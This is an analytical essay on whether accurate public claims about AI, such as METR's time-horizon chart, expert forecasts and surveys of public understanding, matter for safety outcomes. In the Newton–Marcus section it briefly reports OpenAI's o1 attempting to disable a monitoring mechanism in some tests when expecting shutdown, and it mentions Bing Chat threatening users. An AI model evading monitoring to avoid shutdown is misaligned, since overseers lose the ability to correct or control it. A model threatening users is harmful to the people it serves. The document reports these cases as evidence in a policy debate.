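# Does Factual Accuracy in Public Discussion of AI Affect Safety?

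## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) consists largely of claims about what AI systems can do, what they will soon be able to do and what harm they may cause. Researchers, companies, journalists, campaigners and politicians make these claims. They disagree about whether good decisions about AI safety depend on the claims being correct, or whether a simple message that gets people's attention does more good.

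One measurement of AI progress gives an idea of what is at stake, because it reached the public both with and without its qualifications. In March 2025 METR, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, posted a thread on the social network X. In the first post, METR (2025) wrote that "the length of tasks that AIs can do is doubling about every 7 months". It explained in later posts that these were software tasks, that "length" meant the time skilled humans needed, and that "can do" meant success half the time. The first post spread furthest, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *The latest AI scaling graph* that it "took off". A New York Times article, republished in Malaysia by The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), described METR's chart as the piece of AI data that had most caught the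 public's attention.

Ten months after the thread, METR (2026) published a note by one of the chart's main authors listing what the chart does not mean. The "time horizon", METR's name for the measure, is the amount of human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time it can work by itself. For Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time), METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer than on software tasks. Probably only a small fraction of the people who saw the first post ever read the note.

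### Accuracy, and how claims fall short of the evidence

Factual accuracy means how well a claim, and the impression it leaves, match the best available evidence. The definition includes the impression because a true sentence can still mislead, and it refers to available evidence because evidence goes out of date. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools and found that developers who believed the tools made them about 20% faster were 19% slower. Sceptics cited the result, but in a follow-up early in 2026 METR estimated that the effect was now probably a speedup of about 20%, according to an article in The Star. The original finding was sound, but it is false when cited as a fact about current tools. The seven-month doubling time is also out of date, since the recent pace is three to four months, according to the same article.

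A speaker can depart from the full evidence by error, exaggeration, omission or simplification. An error is a falsehood, such as the claim that a two-hour time horizon means an AI agent can work unsupervised for two hours. METR corrects this misreading in the FAQ for its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and adds that AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete.

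Exaggerating a finding means claiming more than the evidence supports. Marcus found people in April 2025 extrapolating from the chart to claim that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. METR had tested software tasks, mostly tidy ones. Speakers can also exaggerate their confidence. Calibration is the agreement between how confident someone is and how often they turn out to be right. METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is an attempt at calibration.

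An omission creates a false impression by leaving out a fact, and the 50% in METR's definition is the detail that people most easily leave out. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The parameter *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any success rate *p* is then *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/β), which would be a quarter of *h* if β were 1. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* explains well why this matters in practice. A developer who checks every output can keep the successes and discard the rest, but a 50% success rate would be a disaster for a company that sends outputs straight to customers.

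Simplification, by contrast, means leaving out detail without creating a false impression on the point at issue, so by definition it does not reduce accuracy. For example, METR could omit the confidence intervals for individual models from its first post because, as it later explained, the important result was the slope of the long-run trend, not the exact time horizon of any model.

People often disagree about whether a sentence simplifies or misleads, as with METR's first post. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the post's wording misleading science communication. Witkin objects that METR's "humans" were, by his estimate, about three people per task, recruited mainly through the staff's professional network and paid hourly, which gave them a reason to be slow. When METR tried some issues from its own codebase, its engineers finished 5 to 18 times faster than the outside contractors.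 METR responds that the trend survives even if every absolute figure is off by a factor of ten. Witkin replies that the errors are not uniform, since experts might cut the time on long tasks far more than on short ones, which would flatten the curve. METR partly answers this by pointing out that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so such errors would change the doubling time little. It concedes that most of the longer tasks have no human timings and that it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

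The objection therefore weakens the absolute lengths more than the claim of rapid growth, and the definition of simplification explains why the two sides fail to address each other's points. Omitting the word "software" matters little to a reader who wants to know whether AI is improving quickly, since METR later found similar exponential trends in other domains, but it badly misleads one who wants to know whether AI can do her own job.

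Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, and a speaker can do it with true or false statements. For example, a speaker can present the same doubling time as a promise of cheap software or as a warning about systems that people may fail to control.

A detailed claim can also be inaccurate. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR disclosed that its curve-fitting had mistakenly included a penalty term until March 2026. The error affected its earlier time horizons, which were stated to the minute and published with intervals. Correcting it lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is well inside the error bars, so the harm was slight. But no reader could have detected the error from the precision of the numbers. The table gives one claim about AI for each combination.

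| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | The programming tasks that AI can complete are getting longer. | An AI with an eight-hour time horizon can do anyone's job for a day. (METR expressly rejects this reading.) |
| **Detailed** | On mostly software tasks, the 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert human time, at which a model should succeed half the time; for visual computer use it is 40 to 100 times shorter. | The time horizons, to the minute and with 95% intervals, that METR calculated before correcting its statistical model in March 2026. |

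### From a claim to an outcome

For a public claim to affect safety, someone has to make it, someone else has to believe it, and the believer has to act on it or start paying attention to the issue. A user, a company or a government then has to make a decision that changes an outcome.

The early steps are easy to see with METR's chart. The article in The Star describes investors who study it closely, AI companies that compete over their scores and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The later steps are harder to trace. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whose decisions the time horizon informs. Its first answer, based on personal experience, is AI safety researchers, who use it to argue that a model lacks some dangerous capability and to plan their next research. Any fall in accidents would come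 several steps after these uses.

Accuracy can be lost at each step of the chain. People may distort a careful claim when they retell it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles, including one in the Guardian, had made substantial errors about its forecasts. Retelling can also go well. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR praised an MIT Technology Review article on misunderstandings of METR's chart as "particularly nuanced". Listeners may also disbelieve a true claim because they distrust the speaker.

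Whether a belief leads to attention depends on salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in the minds of voters or officials. False claims can raise salience just as true ones can, and many people hold correct beliefs about AI without acting on them. When officials make a decision, they may follow their own experts, their party or a lobbyist, in which case public belief affects only whether they take up the subject. The resulting rule may prevent a real harm despite a bad rationale, or fail despite an excellent one because nobody enforces it.

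An inaccurate claim can affect safety when a decision depends on the detail the claim got wrong. For example, someone who takes an eight-hour time horizon to mean eight hours of dependable work may give the system a job that it then botches. Trusting a system with a task it cannot do reliably is called overreliance. A false alarm, meaning a warning that is not followed by the harm it predicted, may also change how people receive the next warning, even if that one is correct.

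Policy attention, the time that governments and legislatures spend on an issue, is distinct from the content of what they decide. A legislature that gives a month to AI after an alarming film may end with a testing requirement, a subsidy for data centres or nothing. For that reason hearings, headlines and shifts in opinion polls do not count as safety outcomes in what follows, however much they may lead to one. A safety outcome is a change in one of these:

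- accidents, in their number or their severity;
- precautions, as when users check a system's answers or a developer delays a release to add safeguards;
- the rules that govern AI development and use, whether a government tightens, loosens or repeals them.

The change can be for the worse.

### Three positions

One camp holds that safety depends on accuracy, because people who misjudge AI will take the wrong precautions and support the wrong rules, and because warnings that prove false will reduce trust. METR's researchers assume something similar when they say they want to establish what is happening in time for policymakers and the public to decide well.

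Others hold that simple framing often works better. They argue that voters and officials have little time, that a memorable message can put AI on the agenda where a page of caveats would not, and that specialists can supply the detail later. Fox, for example, wrote *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* for the "busy and overworked policymaker" and put one key message about exponential growth before the nuances. Advocates disagree about how much they may leave out.

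Sceptics of both camps think public beliefs matter little because officials and companies make the important decisions, and they have their own information and interests. On this view, a better-informed or more frightened public would change few outcomes.

The first two camps disagree about whether a mistaken belief is harmful by the time it influences a decision. The sceptics doubt that mistaken beliefs influence decisions.

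### The deficit model and its critics

Researchers in science communication commonly object that calls for a better-informed public rest on the "deficit model", the assumption that people are wary of science because they know too little about it, so that more knowledge will improve their attitudes. Nerlich (2017) describes the belief among scientists that people would accept science "if they only knew more". Boston Review's *The Inflated Promise of Science Education* adds that, in this model, the public are passive recipients who should accept what scientists tell them more or less uncritically. Applied to AI, the model would predict that people who learned how the systems work would come to share the experts' worry or enthusiasm.

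The sociologist Brian Wynne made one of the best-known cases against it in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where rain had deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Scientists and political leaders first dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, with assurances that the ban would last about three weeks, and then extended it indefinitely. Scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs because they expected contamination to fall soon. Farmers who did so ran up costs and lost compensation. The prediction was based on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium, but the hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and returns to the sheep through the grass.

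The farmers also knew things that the scientists did not. When researchers fenced sheep into plots to test a mineral that might bind the caesium, farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition in enclosures and that this would ruin the experiment. The researchers ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. The Sellafield nuclear site was also nearby, and its operators had a long record of secrecy. Wynne concluded that people judge scientific advice by their experience of the institutions that give it, and that the farmers' distrust was a reasonable response to that experience.

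The US National Academies' *New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication* (2016) also calls the deficit model wrong. According to the Rita Allen Foundation's summary of the same work, *New report on science communication*, communicators have to consider people's goals, needs, values and beliefs as well as their knowledge. Bauer (2007) objected that officials who regard the public as ignorant have an excuse to exclude it from decisions about science. Simis (2016) attributed the model's persistence partly to scientists' training, which leads them to expect audiences to process information rationally, and partly to the lack of formal instruction in communication in many graduate programmes.

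*Science in Society* (2004) used survey methods to test the rival theories together and found that knowledge clearly affects attitudes to science, though the relationship is less simple than in the deficit model. Wynne's case is also a poor reason to dismiss accuracy, because the false statements in Cumbria came from the experts. They made those statements without qualification and did not admit the mistake, and Wynne counts their exaggerated certainty as a major reason why farmers stopped believing them on other matters. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating the Value and Values of Science* similarly warns that when communicators play down the limits of their data, the public finds it harder to understand why scientific advice changes.

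The critics refuted the prediction that informed people will adopt the experts' attitudes. The case for accuracy in public discussion of AI does not depend on that prediction, because a user who wrongly believes that a system is reliable can come to harm whatever her attitude to AI.

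## Why a safety decision might need accurate beliefs about AI

A mistaken belief about AI can lead to a worse decision in some cases and do no harm in others, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an AI system has probability *p* of causing an accident that costs $20 million. If a regulator does nothing, the average cost is 20*p* million dollars. A precaution such as a testing requirement costs $1 million and removes 80% of the harm, so the average total cost is 1 + 4*p* million dollars. A strict measure such as a ban costs $4 million and removes all of the harm.

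Doing nothing is cheapest when *p* is below 6.25%, the point where 20*p* equals 1 + 4*p*. The ban is cheapest only when *p* is above 75%, where 1 + 4*p* reaches 4. Between those values, the regulator should take the cheap precaution. The table lists what regulators with different beliefs about *p* would choose, and what those choices would cost on average if the true probability were 10%. The last two columns do the same for an accident that costs ten times as much.

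| Believed probability | Choice if the harm is 20 | True average cost | Choice if the harm is 200 | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Nothing | 2 | Nothing | 20 |
| 1% | Nothing | 2 | Cheap precaution | 5 |
| 10% (correct) | Cheap precaution | 1.4 | Strict measure | 4 |
| 40% | Cheap precaution | 1.4 | Strict measure | 4 |
| 80% | Strict measure | 4 | Strict measure | 4 |

With the smaller harm, a regulator who puts the risk at 40% is wrong by a factor of four but loses nothing, because she makes the same choice as someone who knows the true figure. If she puts it at 80%, she chooses the ban and wastes 2.6 million. If she puts it at 1%, she does nothing and wastes 0.6 million, so exaggeration is the more expensive mistake here. With the larger harm, the ban is the best choice, so exaggeration costs nothing. But a regulator who puts the risk at 0.5% does nothing and loses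 20 million on average, five times the cost of the ban.

An error therefore matters only when it changes the choice, and which error is worse depends on the size of the harm. The regulator should do nothing if the probability of an accident multiplied by its harm is below 1.25 million, and impose the ban if it is above 15 million, so misjudging how bad an accident would be has the same effect as misjudging how likely it is. Real regulators rarely know any of these costs, but anyone who claims that a false belief about AI is dangerous should still be able to say whose choice it would change.

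### The case against underestimating AI

In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton argued that people who dismiss AI will fail to prepare for it. His Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* divided AI's critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who, like him, think it is real and dangerous. By then ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and GPT-4 had correctly answered the prompts Gary Marcus once used to expose the failings of earlier models. OpenAI had also reported that in tests its new model, o1, tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5% of cases when it had reason to expect a shutdown. Newton feared that people who expected the industry to collapse would take comfort in that and not plan for the harm such models could do once anyone could download one.

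Newton gives good evidence that AI was improving and widely used, but his evidence of complacency is much weaker, since he names nobody who took fewer precautions after listening to a sceptic. He quotes Amazon's security chief, who said that daily attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million in six or seven months, but that figure does not separate attacks that used AI from other attacks.

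Marcus, Newton's main target, replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He called the two camps a false dichotomy, because a stupid AI can be dangerous too. People can use a system that can't tell fact from falsehood to produce propaganda, and an army might use one that makes things up to choose its targets. Marcus also denied holding the view Newton associated with him. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive eventually, though not soon and not from large language models alone. On the question of whether scepticism is comforting, he pointed out that sceptics spend much of their time documenting risks.

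The two men largely agreed on what governments should do, and both wanted a dedicated regulator for AI. Marcus would have bet heavily that larger language models were bringing diminishing returns, but he thought that even a 5% chance he was wrong was reason to start preparing immediately, partly because a global treaty tends to take a decade. The two men's beliefs about the pace of AI were very different but led to the same choice, as with the regulators in the table who believe 10% and 40%.

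Beliefs about AI affect which precautions people take. Dave Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, distinguished two ways a new technology can fail. It may work as intended but have unexpected results when used on a much larger scale, or it may never work properly and institutions come to depend on it anyway. Limits on use make sense for a powerful system that works, but a hospital or police force about to buy a defective one needs independent tests and the freedom to refuse it. An official who worries only about AI that works too well may never check whether the product she is considering works.

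Other critics were harsher. In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus quoted the educator Benjamin Riley, who thought Newton was wrong about who the sceptics were and what they believed. The writer Edward Ongweso Jr. objected that calling AI "real" or "fake" doesn't explain which workplaces adopt it or why. These complaints are fair. Newton wanted a more accurate picture of AI, but he misdescribed the people he disagreed with.

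But Newton was right about the pace. In the second reply, Marcus argued that progress had been rapid until 2022 and had since slowed, citing Google's Gemini 2, which scored 35.1 on the LiveBench test, up from its predecessor's 34.3. Later measurements, including the faster doubling of METR's time horizons, have made this claim outdated. Marcus had also written that nobody had come close to a robust solution to the models' weakness in mathematical reasoning. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that an AI model had solved the last remaining problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score on that tier had been about 5% in July 2025.

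Marcus has admitted one such mistake. He had not expected AI to master Winograd schemas so soon. These tests of common sense require a program to work out what a pronoun refers to. His prediction that more data and computing power would not be enough on their own has held up better, and Karpf gave him credit for it when OpenAI turned to o1. High scores in mathematics also do not refute his complaint that the systems are unreliable. It would have been a mistake to relax because of his forecast, though anyone following his advice would have started preparing in 2024.

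### The case against overestimating it

An exaggerated belief can also change a decision. In 2016, as Karpf recalls, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Had medical schools listened, patients would now have too few radiologists. Karpf suggests judging mistaken predictions by the power behind them. A start-up founder's claims about transforming education don't concern him much, but they concern him a great deal if the US Department of Education is about to give that founder billions of dollars. He also thinks some predictions are attempts to influence a decision. For example, he regards Elon Musk's claim that his tunnelling company would make high-speed rail irrelevant as an effort to block a competing public project.

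Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a much broader argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, technologies that change society profoundly but slowly because businesses have to build products around them and reorganise their work. Factories had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it measurably raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people overestimate AI partly because they treat test scores as a measure of usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and is a poor measure of whether a model could practise law.

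In policy, they worry that a government expecting an uncontrollable superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will probably try to limit who can obtain powerful models. They call this approach nonproliferation and argue that it would concentrate the market in a few companies. A flaw in one company's model would then expose every product that relied on it, and only that company's staff would have the access needed for serious safety research. The worked decision above leaves out this possibility because its strict measure costs money but never adds to the harm. If a strict measure can add to the harm, exaggeration may be dangerous even when the stakes are very high.

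Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the opposite error is possible. They favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Much of this would help whatever AI turns out to be, including incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known risks. But they also recommend, cautiously and with a readiness to change course, encouraging companies to release models openly, which could make a superintelligence harder to control. An official needs a view on the future of AI to judge open release, though not to support incident reporting.

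Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but not their account of the risks. He thought that a technology whose dangers surprise even its developers might justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can sell. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concedes that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because criminals do not have to reorganise a workplace before they can use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted hacking. They still prefer better defences to restrictions, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the most capable ones. A reader who correctly believes that AI will change employment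 slowly could therefore make a serious mistake by concluding that a hospital has decades to secure its computers.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but this now looks doubtful. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not quite refute the prediction, because people often give to charity voluntarily, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised to tests that use charitable giving. Still, the result makes it unwise for a government to rely on people to resist persuasion by AI.

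In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they suspect that the word "normal" in their essay's title led some readers to think they regarded AI's effects as predictable, when they had argued for resilience because nobody can foresee those effects. They say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they did not think it would get their purpose across. Although the two researchers object to exaggeration, they chose a less exact title because it communicated better.

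Critics of AI can also spread exaggeration. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product and then warns about the consequences. The case of ShotSpotter, as Karpf describes it, fits the term. The company sells police forces a network of acoustic sensors that is supposed to detect and locate gunfire. In 2012, a New York Times article raised concerns about privacy and surveillance that make most sense if the system works. In 2024, the newspaper reported that an audit had found the system was wasting New York officers' time. Police departments had spent millions on a product whose error rate, according to Karpf, was always too high. The privacy concern was legitimate, but a city council that heard only that criticism could reasonably have concluded that the product was effective.

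In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) applies a similar argument to warnings about AGI. He writes that "one of the biggest risks of AGI stems from believing in it", because people who expect superhuman AI within six to ten years may over-rely on today's brittle systems. He objects in particular to words like "scheming", arguing that people will trust a system less if they hear that it malfunctioned, but will think it is clever if they hear that it schemed. He also believes that speculative fears lead to needlessly complicated regulation and draw attention away from the companies that decide how to build and sell AI.

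The argument about trust is plausible, but Salvaggio supports it with impressions from conferences and policy meetings, not with evidence of how users behaved after hearing such warnings. Some of his scepticism about capabilities also now looks wrong. In October 2025 he called the technology "hopelessly stupid" and attributed many apparent improvements to more fluent language and better product design, but fluent language does not explain the FrontierMath results. His worry about misplaced trust is still reasonable, because a model can excel at mathematics and be unfit to decide who receives a benefit payment. He also acknowledges that warnings about existential risk have persuaded lawmakers and journalists far more than the sceptics' arguments have, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks accuracy is enough to win attention.

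### What accuracy means when experts disagree

These arguments all assume that someone can say which beliefs about AI are accurate. For some harms this is fairly easy. In 2025 the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, written by 96 experts, said that AI was already causing harm through scams, non-consensual intimate images, biased decisions and violations of privacy. It found only partial evidence for large effects on employment, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control over AI. Experts make very different predictions about those risks.

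A speaker can be accurate about a disputed risk by describing the dispute. People who say AI will certainly escape human control and people who say it certainly will not are both claiming more than the evidence supports, even though one side will turn out to be right. A regulator can learn from an accurate description of the dispute how unsure she should be, though not what will happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will reach a consensus, because the two sides start from different assumptions and interpret the same evidence differently. They also reject calculations like the one at the start of this section. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game, but there is no comparable record or precise model for a catastrophe caused by AI. Forecasters' estimates are personal judgments and often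 differ by orders of magnitude.

This objection is strong against any policy that depends on a precise probability, but weaker where many different probabilities lead to the same choice. In the example with the smaller harm, the cheap precaution was best for every probability from 6.25% to 75%, so a regulator could have chosen well with only a rough idea of the risk. But estimates that range from 0.1% to 50% fall on both sides of the lower threshold, so the calculation cannot show which choice is best. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can be sure whether some restrictions would raise or lower the risk, and no estimate of *p* would resolve that uncertainty.

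Some of the uncertainty may be temporary. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, is similarly uncertain. The true risk may be zero, and research could help show whether it is. Unlike the astronomers, AI researchers have no agreed measurement to make, and companies are releasing new models while researchers look for one.

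### How much evidence policy should wait for

The question of how long governments should wait became urgent in California in 2024, when legislators passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a law that addresses a poorly understood risk may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to study marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint setting out in advance which policy should follow from which discovery. People who disagreed about how likely a danger was could then still agree on what to do if it appeared.

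Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported a sudden increase in such calls and said many of them implied that governments should not act on catastrophic risks until researchers had learned more.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier for researchers to measure than others. And a system can work well for a long time before it fails. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and those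 successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

Their argument shows a weakness in any definition of accuracy based on the best available evidence, including this report's. If developers control most of the evidence, a belief can match it perfectly and still be too reassuring.

Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy used similar language in 1990. Casper and colleagues rightly criticise the 2024 statement for not listing the company affiliations of five of its seventeen signatories. But neither the history nor the affiliations show that the statement is wrong. Tobacco companies demanded more evidence when they already had a good deal of it, whereas the evidence on some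 AI risks is thin.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They liken the first to banning a food ingredient and the second to requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts on the packet. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt a reporting rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process regulations, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

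The worked decision shows how much such a rule could be worth. Suppose that officials facing the harm of 20 million think *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 80%. The average is 40.5%, so they take the cheap precaution, at an average cost of 2.62 million. If they could learn the true value first, they would do nothing at 1%, at an average cost of 0.2 million, and impose the ban at 80%, at a cost of 4 million. These average 2.1 million, so a reporting rule that revealed the truth in time would be worth up to 0.52 million. If the officials were unsure only whether *p* was 10% or 40%, the rule would be worth nothing, because they would take the cheap precaution in either case.

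The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard only to highly committal policy, and they too favour transparency requirements, a registry of capable models and the reporting of harmful incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that governments may sometimes need to know more before they impose a ban. The two groups still disagree about harms so large that the first clear evidence would be the disaster itself. Bommasani and colleagues hope that laboratory tests and monitoring will give early warning, but this will work only if the danger appears in stages. For a harm that arrives all at once, the larger example in the table is the better guide. In that example, the regulator who waited for proof lost the most.

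Narayanan and Kapoor also support measures that produce evidence. In their reply to Thompson, they list transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as policies that people on both sides of the debate accept. They say the US federal government had yet to take concrete action on any of these, and they blame a system with too many veto points and too much procedure. If they are right, correcting false beliefs about AI would not have been enough to get these policies adopted, because that system was the main obstacle.

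## What people believe AI can do, and what users' mistakes cost

False public claims about AI can cause harm most directly through users who believe them, because no legislature or company board has to act first. Someone who thinks her car can drive itself may look away from the road that same afternoon. Pollsters have measured what people believe about AI fairly often, but they have rarely followed the same people to see how they then used the technology.

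### What the public knows

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. They published mainly the answers about attitudes but released the full data, which Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to study what people know. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. But asked what a chatbot does when it replies, only 28% chose the answer Mishra counts as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a person in the background writes each answer.

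Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database. About half of respondents (51%) knew that a "hallucination" is something the AI has made up. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% to 49%), but the gap may be chance, since the margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for any part of it. Still, if using chatbots taught people how they work, regular users should have been clearly ahead.

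Mishra thinks people who believe chatbots get their answers from a database will trust those answers too much, because they assume someone has verified them. That is plausible, but the pollsters did not ask whether these respondents checked answers less often. The question is also slightly out of date, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and some respondents who chose the database may have had that in mind. Even people who know the correct answer may not know how reliable a chatbot is. Someone who has learned that it "guesses words" could easily conclude that it is useless at mathematics, which would be wrong by 2026.

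In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. They found that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and 96% had heard at least a little. When asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, while only 8% named robots or science fiction and 3% named search engines. These first associations are little evidence of what people fear about AI.

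Pew also found that 18% of all adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, 22% were somewhat confident, and 8% had little or no confidence. The other half did not use them. Among users alone, nearly four in ten were highly confident and about one in six had little or no confidence. The two surveys questioned different people, so nobody can tell from them whether the confident users are the ones who misunderstand how chatbots work.

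### Forecasts by the public, experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the public's answers with those of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked all three groups the same questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Two of the questions used METR's time horizon, this time at 80% success instead of 50%.

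| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year by which AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median forecast of the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The public expected slower progress and less benefit from AI than the experts did. It had also barely changed its mind about how much AI would affect society by 2040. On a ten-point scale of technological impact, superforecasters who had answered nine months earlier moved up by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

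The experts' answers are not a reliable standard for judging the public's. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came close to the other two, with more than seven months to go.

The later dates also look slow. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, that would take about ten months and put the 8-hour mark in early 2027. At the more recent pace of about four months per doubling, it would come before the end of 2026. The experts' two medians imply that the horizon would take more than two years to double after 2026, so anyone who quotes 2030 as the expert view is quoting a forecast of a sharp slowdown.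 The experts may be right, since trends do break and METR has few long tasks with which to measure such models.

Experts have underestimated AI progress before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts in the field put it at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%, but AI did win gold by then. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results of the panel that answered the 2026 questions. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An accurate report of expert opinion would therefore give a wide range of dates and mention that past forecasts have tended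 to be too slow.

One possible reason for the public's slower timelines is that most people have not used the best models. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% with the release of GPT-5, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were then by far the strongest on difficult questions. Altman's figures show that few people had seen these models at work, but they don't show whether seeing them changes people's beliefs. To test that, pollsters would need to record which model each respondent uses, and the surveys above did not report this.

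Users mainly need to judge correctly which tasks to trust a system with. Whether better knowledge would change people's views on policy is a separate question.

### Calibrated trust

The human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See set out the standard account in *Trust in Automation* (2004). Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse the system, and too little leads them not to use it where it would help. Lee and See added that trust should also rise and fall with the system's capability, and should distinguish one function or situation from another. A driver might be right to let her car keep its distance on a clear motorway but wrong to do so near roadworks.

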